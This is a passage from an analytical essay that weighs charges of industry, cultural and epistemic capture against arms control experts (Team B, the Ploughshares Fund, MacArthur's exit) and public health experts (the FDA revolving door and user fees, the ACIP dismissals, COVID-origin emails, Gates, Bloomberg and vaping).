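| The Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | It had 235 |
| It would field a mobile missile defence system | It didn't |
| The CIA was wrong to expect the SS-16 mobile missile programme to stay small | The Soviet Union deployed no SS-16s |
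| It might upgrade its SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | It upgraded none |
| Its military build-up would continue, and the needs of the civilian economy wouldn't restrain it | It had just cut the rate of its military spending, and didn't raise it again for nine years |

Garthoff concludes that almost all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He had worked on arms control negotiations, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but the number of bombers is a matter of fact. Later interviews with Soviet officials also counted against Team B's central claim. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a 1968 Soviet defence ministry study showing that the Soviet Union couldn't win a nuclear war even if it struck first. William Burr of the National Security Archive, which obtained the interviews, adds that the CIA's more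 conventional analysts had also misunderstood Soviet thinking.

Team B is also a good example of selection. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that the panel represented only one segment of opinion, so its composition had "predetermined" the outcome. The advisory board wanted a gloomier estimate, and some of its members helped choose the panel that wrote one. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort.

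Two other senators defended Team B. Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee had judged the quality of the two assessments without asking which was correct. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose sceptics, since their job was to find out whether the data could support a different conclusion. He compared it to asking people who had doubted the "missile gap", an earlier false alarm about Soviet missiles, to review the estimates behind it. Moynihan was right that a panel of sceptics can be useful, provided everyone knows that it is one. He also proposed judging each side by how well it predicted events. In 1978 he thought the CIA had failed that test, but Team B later failed it too.

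Scholars disagree about how much harm this did. Podvig (2008), in *The window of vulnerability that wasn't*, writes that the panel influenced later American estimates of Soviet intentions, but Garthoff thinks its direct effect was small. The charge of mirror-imaging has continued since the Soviet Union collapsed. The National Institute for Public Policy introduced its excerpts in March 2025 by arguing that some of the same faults still distort American assessments of the country's adversaries. That may be true, but the introduction gives no current examples and doesn't mention how Team B's forecasts turned out.

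### The Ploughshares Fund and the Iran deal

Arms control experts have depended on a succession of patrons. The CIA secretly supported some university research until the 1960s. From the 1970s the Ford Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation paid for a lot of arms control work, but most large foundations lost interest after the Cold War. Having so few donors makes the field an obvious candidate for epistemic capture.

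Critics have mostly aimed this charge at the Ploughshares Fund, a San Francisco grantmaker that wants to reduce and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons. It backed the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. In a May 2016 *New York Times Magazine* profile, Ben Rhodes, an adviser to President Obama, said of the new experts who had appeared in support of the deal, "We created an echo chamber." He named Ploughshares as one of the outside groups the White House had used.

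Two weeks later the Associated Press reported that the fund's grants for 2015 included $282,500 to the Arms Control Association, $225,000 to the Brookings Institution and $576,500 to J Street, a liberal Jewish group that campaigned for the deal. The broadcaster NPR received $100,000 to help it cover the deal and related subjects. NPR interviewed the fund's president, Joseph Cirincione, at least twice that year, and told listeners only once that his organisation helped pay for its reporting.

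The strong version of the charge is that one donor with a fixed aim paid for experts, campaigners and journalists who seemed independent of each other. Mike Pompeo, then a congressman who opposed the deal, complained that NPR wouldn't interview him.

Ploughshares replied that foundations often support coverage of neglected subjects, and that its money did not influence what journalists reported. NPR said it kept donors out of editorial decisions and pointed to Republicans it had put on air. Rhodes defended the campaign as an effort to explain an agreement that its supporters believed in. The fund had also published the grants in its annual report and openly wanted fewer nuclear weapons. Anyone who looked could therefore take its views into account, though an NPR listener who heard Cirincione without the disclosure could not.

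A group linked to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC reportedly planned to spend more than $20 million on advertising against the deal, while the four Ploughshares grants above came to about $1.2 million. Advertising doesn't create experts, but a campaign of that size makes it hard to argue that Ploughshares controlled the debate.

The best evidence against capture would be support from experts the fund hadn't chosen. In August 2015, 29 prominent scientists, including Nobel laureates and former designers of nuclear weapons, wrote to Obama to praise the deal. They weren't a random sample, but few of them needed Ploughshares grants for their careers. To support the charge, a critic would have to show that the fund turned away good researchers because they doubted the deal, and nobody seems to have shown this.

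Rhodes's remark suggests that the captor was the White House rather than Ploughshares. If the experts were repeating what officials had given them, the White House had influenced them and Ploughshares had only helped pay for it. Haas's warning that leaders call in experts to justify what they already want to do seems to fit the episode at least as well as epistemic capture does.

Other funders kept further from politics. Open Philanthropy (2014) published notes of a conversation in which the Carnegie Corporation said it funds policy research, unofficial diplomacy with Iran and North Korea, and training for new nuclear experts, but no direct political advocacy. This makes Carnegie less vulnerable to the complaints about Ploughshares. But a funder that trains newcomers to a field could influence the field's opinions for longer than one that pays for a campaign.

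### After the MacArthur Foundation left

In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would stop funding work on nuclear weapons because the work wasn't having enough impact. The Carnegie Corporation was the only other large foundation then active in the field. When a major donor leaves, there is a rare chance to see how much a group of experts depended on its money.

If MacArthur had only been a patron, its departure should have left the field smaller but with much the same balance of opinion. If it had been sustaining one set of views, those views should have become less common once the money ran out. Egeland and Pelopidas expected a shift towards weapons makers and governments because those funders' share of the money would rise. Suppose foundations give a field $40 million a year, and companies and governments give $20 million. If one foundation withdraws $15 million, the share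 from companies and governments grows from 33 to 44 percent, even though they give no more than before.

Nobody has published the comparison that would settle this, and it would be hard to do well. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, while MacArthur's last grants were still supporting some groups, and the war changed many people's minds about deterrence. A researcher would have to separate experts who changed their views because of the war from those who left because they lost their funding.

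But MacArthur left because governments weren't listening, so it hadn't captured policy. It may still have influenced what experts studied.

Part of the replacement money has come from donors connected to effective altruism. Longview Philanthropy set up a fund for nuclear weapons policy and hired Carl Robichaud, who had managed the Carnegie Corporation's nuclear grants and was the person Open Philanthropy spoke to in 2014. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, also makes grants in the field. These donors have probably replaced only some of what MacArthur gave. An arms control researcher looking for foundation money may now have to apply to the movement that funds much of AI safety, and to people who previously worked for another of the field's main donors.

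### How well each charge fits

The charge of industry capture fits the big foreign policy think tanks fairly well. The weapons industry is a plausible captor, its funding of think tanks is documented, and at least one weapons company admitted that it hoped to discourage criticism. But no comparison shows that the money changed the experts' conclusions. If it did, this is corrosive capture, which here would mean that experts became too tolerant of large arsenals. The charge fits specialist arms control groups less well, and it hardly fits the people behind the ABM Treaty.

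Cultural capture fits arms control experts poorly, although they do share a culture. Cohn and Larkin both describe how learning the field's language changed them, but they learned it from other experts, without any industry having to be involved. Team B's version of the charge was partly right about the CIA's forecasts in the 1960s. But its members then replaced one set of untested assumptions about Soviet leaders with another that proved less accurate.

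The field's funding supports the charge of epistemic capture better than anything critics have shown about its beliefs. A few foundations have supported much of the work, and Ploughshares was committed to a conclusion. But Ploughshares was open about that commitment, it had wealthy opponents, and many experts who didn't depend on it agreed with it about Iran. The charge would become more serious if the field came to rely on a single group of donors, which is more likely since MacArthur stopped funding it.

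## How the three charges fit public health experts

Public health experts have an obvious regulated industry, which arms control experts mostly lack. Drug companies can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and their vaccine sales depend heavily on a committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Corrosive Capture?* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) says that if any agency looks at first sight like a plausible case of capture, it is a gatekeeper like the FDA, which oversees a rich and powerful industry.

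### Where the FDA's cancer reviewers went

In 2016 two doctors in Oregon, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, published a count of FDA reviewers who later worked for drug companies. Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*, reports that they identified 55 people who had reviewed new blood and cancer drugs between 2001 and 2010, then searched staff records, LinkedIn, the medical literature and company websites. About half still worked at the FDA. Of the 26 who had left, 15 had gone to work or consult for the industry, which is 27 percent of all the reviewers. Bien and Prasad couldn't trace eight people. If all eight had joined the industry too, the share would be 42 percent.

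In *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*, Prasad told KFF Health News that reviewers who hope to work for a company one day might give companies the benefit of the doubt. Reviewers of cancer drugs have plenty of room to do this, because many trials measure whether a tumour shrinks rather than whether patients live longer. Cardiologists used a similar substitute for survival when they judged heart drugs by whether the drugs suppressed arrhythmias.

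Joshua Sharfstein, once the FDA's second-ranking official, replied that so many people check each decision that one reviewer would struggle to do anything improper. He also thought former reviewers served the public by helping companies do the research the agency needs to see.

Bien and Prasad found no impropriety, as The Scientist's *Q&A* points out, but their method could hardly have detected any. A better test would check whether reviewers who later joined the industry had been more lenient than colleagues who stayed at the agency. The FDA keeps the documents on rejected drugs secret, so outsiders can't run that test properly. A company might even prefer to hire the strictest reviewers, because those reviewers know what the agency will object to.

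A later study looked at political appointees across the US health department from 2004 to 2020. Daniel Carpenter co-wrote it, according to Harvard University's *Study counts U.S. healthcare regulators in ‘revolving door’ with private industry*. Axios' *1 in 3 HHS appointees leave for industry jobs, study finds* (2023) reports that about 15 percent of the appointees had come directly from industry and 32 percent went straight to it afterwards. More than half of the appointees at the CDC went straight to industry when they left.

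BioSpace's *FDA's Lost Leaders* reports that more than half of the FDA's top officials left within about a year around the start of Donald Trump's second term, and that many joined drug companies. These figures don't show why they left. The administration forced out Peter Marks, who ran vaccine regulation, for example, so it would be strange to treat his next job as a reward he had been working towards.

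### Companies that pay for their own reviews

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has aimed to finish reviews by set deadlines. Every five years the two sides negotiate new terms, which go to Congress. The fees now cover over 60 percent of the cost of drug reviews, according to the National Law Review. Carpenter told the Project On Government Oversight that the system is "unique in the degree to which industry sets the terms of the agenda" (*FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached*).

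Carpenter doesn't think the FDA shuts out new companies to benefit old ones and, according to Wallach, presents evidence against the idea. Wallach says Carpenter has more sympathy for the idea that the industry's fees let it shape the debate about how to regulate drugs. The result would be corrosive capture, with hurried and lax reviews. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

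But companies weren't the only ones who wanted faster reviews. AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand quicker access to experimental drugs, and Congress has renewed the fees every time they were due to expire. Carpenter and Moss accept that looser regulation is less likely to be capture when voters keep endorsing it through elections than when an agency loosens the rules by itself. A critic therefore needs to find something the companies won in the negotiations that patients and Congress didn't want.

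The Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) argues that the fees don't protect the FDA from politicians. The Trump administration laid off nearly 3,500 FDA employees in July 2025, and the agency stops collecting fees whenever the government shuts down.

Some of the FDA's critics have since helped run it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who used to call such agencies "sock puppets" of industry, became health secretary in 2025. Prasad, who had said that the revolving door is "why the agency works for pharmaceutical interests", became the FDA's head of vaccines. Yet Bloomberg Law's *RFK Jr. Taps Drug Chief From Revolving Door He Vowed to Close* reports that the new head of drug regulation came from the industry. CEPR's *Expose the Heist*, which agrees with Kennedy's old criticisms, argues that his FDA is approving drugs faster and on less evidence. If so, replacing the people didn't remove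 the pressure, which suggests that the fees or politics matter more than who holds the jobs.

### The dismissal of the vaccine advisers

In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the CDC on who should get which vaccines and when. His stated reason was industry capture. BioSpace's *Conflicts of Interest in Vaccine Committees Have Been Plunging for Decades* quotes his claim that the committee had become "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine".

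Kennedy also said that 97 percent of ACIP members had conflicts of interest. Eglovitch (2025), in *Study disputes claims of rampant conflicts of interest within ACIP and VRBAC*, traces this to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* traces a similar claim to a 2009 audit, which found omissions on disclosure forms that members of all the CDC's advisory bodies had submitted in 2007. Omissions on a form don't show that a member took money from a drug company, and neither document is evidence about the people Kennedy dismissed.

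Two months later Genevieve Kanter, Peter Lurie and Toni Mankowitz published more recent figures in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers very low*, they used a government database of the conflicts of interest ACIP members declared for each meeting from 2000 to 2024. The Sun's *Vaccine panel conflicts at historic low when Kennedy fired members* reports that the share declaring a conflict fell from 42.8 percent to 5 percent. On a committee of 17, 5 percent is about one person. On the FDA's separate vaccine panel, the rate had been below 4 percent since 2010.

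The two rates aren't quite comparable. The ACIP database includes past and pending ties, while the FDA figure counts only members who needed a waiver to take part, so the ACIP rate may overstate how common conflicts were. ACIP also expected members with a current conflict to stay out of discussions and votes on the product involved. Fierce Healthcare's *Conflicts of interest at CDC's ACIP were at 'historic low'* adds that conflicts involving income from vaccine makers had been "virtually eliminated". Lurie used to work at the FDA, and the study relies on what members chose to declare, but Kennedy hasn't produced better data.

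Advisers may favour vaccine makers without taking their money, as Kennedy could reply. But the claim that ACIP is a rubber stamp can still be tested, and two of its decisions cost manufacturers money. In 1999 it withdrew its recommendation of RotaShield, the vaccine in the congressional report, after doctors linked it to a dangerous bowel obstruction in babies. In 2016 it advised against using FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, because it was working badly.

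Kennedy would have had a better case against some other panels. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* reports that members with conflicts of interest cast 32 percent of the votes on the FDA's advisory panel for digestive drugs in the late 1990s and about 10 percent in 2016–2020. All of these members had waivers that allowed them to vote.

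### What virologists wrote in private

Critics often accuse COVID-19 advisers of protecting one another and a shared view. The best-documented example is the dispute over where the virus came from, because congressional investigators obtained the scientists' private messages. The dispute also fits Kwak's theory unusually well, because virologists were judging whether a virology laboratory in Wuhan might have caused the pandemic, and a positive answer would probably have brought strict new controls on their own field.

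On 31 January 2020 Kristian Andersen, a virologist in California, told Anthony Fauci, who ran the US government's infectious disease institute, that parts of the new coronavirus's genome might look engineered. Fauci and Francis Collins, the head of the National Institutes of Health, joined a call about this the next day. Around then Andersen wrote to colleagues that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely". Another virologist, Andrew Rambaut, worried that there would be a political uproar if serious scientists accused China of even an accident. He suggested that he and his colleagues say they couldn't distinguish an escape from natural evolution, and so were content to ascribe the virus to nature. Andersen called this reasonable, though he disliked mixing politics with science.

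In March the two men and three colleagues published "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". A month later Andersen told his co-authors privately that he still wasn't fully convinced that nobody had grown the virus in a laboratory.

Andersen and another author, Robert Garry, defended the paper before a House of Representatives subcommittee in 2023. They said new evidence had changed their minds. For example, researchers had found a coronavirus in pangolins with a nearly identical version of a feature that had seemed suspicious, which showed that the feature could arise in nature. They denied that Fauci had told them what to conclude. Critics pointed out that Andersen's group received a large NIH grant soon after the paper appeared. He replied that reviewers had scored the application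 in November 2019, before anyone knew about the virus.

The inquiries haven't settled where COVID-19 came from. The subcommittee's Republican majority concluded in December 2024 that a laboratory accident was the most likely explanation. In June 2025 a World Health Organization (WHO) expert group thought the weight of the evidence favoured spread from animals, but said it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China hadn't shared the data the group needed.

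The messages count against the simplest version of the charge, since the virologists began by taking a laboratory escape seriously, and scientists ought to change their minds when they learn more. But Andersen's doubts in April don't fit the confident sentence he had published in March. Concern for colleagues and for relations with China may have influenced how certain the paper sounded, even if it didn't produce the conclusion.

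A February 2020 letter in *The Lancet* is harder to defend. Its 27 signatories condemned "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin and declared no competing interests. Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, ran a nonprofit that had passed American research money to the Wuhan laboratory. *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure 16 months later.

A similar argument broke out over lockdowns. In October 2020 three epidemiologists, including Martin Kulldorff and Jay Bhattacharya, published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed letting people at low risk live normally while society protected the vulnerable. Four days later Collins emailed Fauci about these "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a "quick and devastating published take down". Collins later said the plan would have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. Thousands of scientists signed a statement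 against the declaration. Vaccines became available two months after it was published, so delaying infections saved lives.

It was reasonable to think the declaration was wrong, but Collins also controlled much of the country's funding for medical research, so scientists who agreed with the declaration had reason to keep quiet. In 2023 he admitted that public health officials tend to attach "infinite value" to stopping a disease and none to the disruption of people's lives. This is good evidence of a shared blind spot, but the blind spot seems to have come from the profession's own habits, much as arms control experts learned their way of talking from each other.

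### The Gates Foundation and the WHO

Countries' membership dues provide less than a fifth of the WHO's income. The rest is voluntary, and donors usually decide what the WHO must spend it on. The Gates Foundation has provided roughly a tenth of the total in recent years, more than nearly any government. More than half of its grants to the WHO have been for polio. Critics say this lets a private foundation set the priorities of a public body.

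The most specific complaint came from Arata Kochi, who ran the WHO's malaria programme. In a 2007 internal memo, he warned that the Gates Foundation's money had locked leading malaria scientists into a "cartel". Because their funding was linked, he wrote, each had an interest in protecting the others' work, and the WHO was finding it hard to get independent reviews. One dispute was over whether to give infants preventive malaria drugs, which the foundation's researchers favoured. The foundation replied that it didn't hold scientists captive and that it encouraged outside review.

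Kochi was describing epistemic capture almost exactly. But a US expert panel then judged the treatment worth pursuing, and the WHO recommended it in 2010. The foundation had asked for the panel, so the panel was an imperfect check. Still, the outcome suggests that the researchers may have been right about the drugs, even if Kochi was also right about the reviews.

The foundation's defenders rightly point out that the world's governments adopted the goal of eradicating polio in 1988, twelve years before the foundation existed. Its money may have kept polio ahead of other diseases for longer than governments would have chosen, but the foundation didn't create the priority. In 2022 governments also agreed to raise their dues gradually to half of the WHO's core budget, which would make the WHO less dependent on donors of all kinds.

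### Bloomberg and vaping

Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, has given more than $1 billion to tobacco control. In 2019 his foundation, Bloomberg Philanthropies, announced a further $160 million to fight vaping by teenagers, partly by campaigning to ban flavoured e-cigarettes. The foundation also pays for the WHO's reports on tobacco, and Bloomberg is one of the WHO's global ambassadors.

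Critics say this money has made the field neglect adult smokers, who could reduce the harm to their health by switching to e-cigarettes. In 2021, fifteen past presidents of the main scientific society for nicotine research argued that the focus on teenagers had drawn attention away from the benefits of e-cigarettes for adults. The same year, the Philippine drug regulator admitted to legislators that it had taken money from a Bloomberg-funded group while working on vaping rules.

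The field's defenders reply that the danger to teenagers was real. More than a quarter of American high school students vaped in 2019. Bloomberg has also been open about his goals, and he doesn't always achieve them. In 2022, for example, the Philippines adopted a law that relaxed its rules on vaping and took most of the responsibility away from the drug regulator.

Britain is a useful comparison because its experts depend less on Bloomberg's money. England's public health agency said in 2015 that vaping was about 95 percent less harmful than smoking, and British doctors often recommend it to smokers. A Cochrane review later found strong evidence that e-cigarettes help more people quit than nicotine patches or gum. This suggests the critics have a point about adults. But far fewer British teenagers were vaping at the time, so funding isn't the only difference between the two countries. The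 95 percent figure was also a rough estimate by a small panel, some of whose members had links to the industry.

The tobacco industry funds research too. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year to a new foundation that supports alternatives to cigarettes. Its former sister company, Philip Morris USA, had lobbied in the 2000s for the FDA to regulate tobacco, as many health campaigners wanted. Wallach thinks it is easy to see this lobbying as an attempt to keep out new competitors. A law giving the FDA that power passed in 2009. When the FDA extended it to e-cigarettes in 2016, small vaping companies needed an approval that a large tobacco company could afford much more easily. Like Yandle's Baptists, the campaigners had wanted the law for their own reasons.

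### Kennedy's own advisers

Critics of the old vaccine advisers now face the third charge too. Kennedy previously chaired Children's Health Defense, a group that campaigns against vaccines, and he personally chose the new committee. Voices for Vaccines' *Statement concerning June 2025 ACIP meeting* says that several of his first eight appointees had publicly questioned COVID-19 policies or vaccines in general, and lists anti-vaccine advocacy among their backgrounds. It adds that others broadly supported routine childhood vaccination. Democratic senators accused Kennedy of giving a platform to "conspiracy theorists".

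Kulldorff, who co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, became the committee's chair. He and another appointee, Robert Malone, had been expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. Removing people with industry ties therefore still left some members with financial ties.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees in March 2026. Murphy found that Kennedy had ignored a US legal requirement that advisory committees be balanced and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy also set aside the new committee's votes, including votes to weaken the recommendations for COVID-19 shots and hepatitis B vaccination at birth, and blocked a cut in the number of routine childhood vaccines.

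The administration appealed only the block on the appointees. At a hearing in October, the appeals court's chief judge said that Murphy hadn't explained what gave him the power to impose it. So the administration might win on that point without showing that Kennedy chose his advisers fairly.

The committee did not meet between Murphy's ruling and the October hearing. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) describes the consequences, including unanswered questions about measles vaccination during an outbreak. The Infectious Diseases Society of America, which publishes IDSA Reporter, is one of the groups that sued. In June 2026 the government gave ACIP a new charter, which narrows its role in recommending vaccines and puts more emphasis on other ways of preventing disease. The health department is accepting nominations for new members until the end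 of December.

Kennedy's supporters might fairly say that the old committee was selected too, since people who doubt vaccines rarely become vaccine experts. But American selection can't explain why experts in many countries with different funders also think that routine childhood vaccines are safe and effective. The new committee's doubts don't have similar support from experts abroad.

The next health secretary could use the same power to pick advisers with the opposite belief. Wagner argues that US law lets political officials under any president choose the outside scientists who review an agency's work, and often lets them hide how they intervened. The balance requirement that Murphy enforced is one of the few limits on this power.

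### Which charges hold up

The charge of industry capture is fairly convincing against the FDA. Drug companies pay most of the cost of reviewing their own products, help negotiate the terms and later hire many of the reviewers. If this has made the agency too lenient, it is probably weak capture, because patients would be worse off if nobody checked new drugs. The charge was about twenty years out of date when applied to the vaccine advisers Kennedy dismissed.

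Cultural capture explains part of the dispute over the virus's origin. The virologists had a professional interest in the answer, and their messages show that they considered how it would affect politics and science. But they also had new evidence, and the messages don't show how much each mattered. In the argument over lockdowns, there is strong evidence that the experts shared an outlook, but no outside group captured them.

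The Gates Foundation and Bloomberg Philanthropies have clearly influenced which problems experts work on. The evidence that they changed what experts believe is weaker, though better for vaping than for polio. The charge of epistemic capture fits Kennedy's committee best, because Kennedy, whose beliefs were already known, replaced every member at once, and the new members then voted to weaken vaccine recommendations. His power came from his office rather than from a donor's money.
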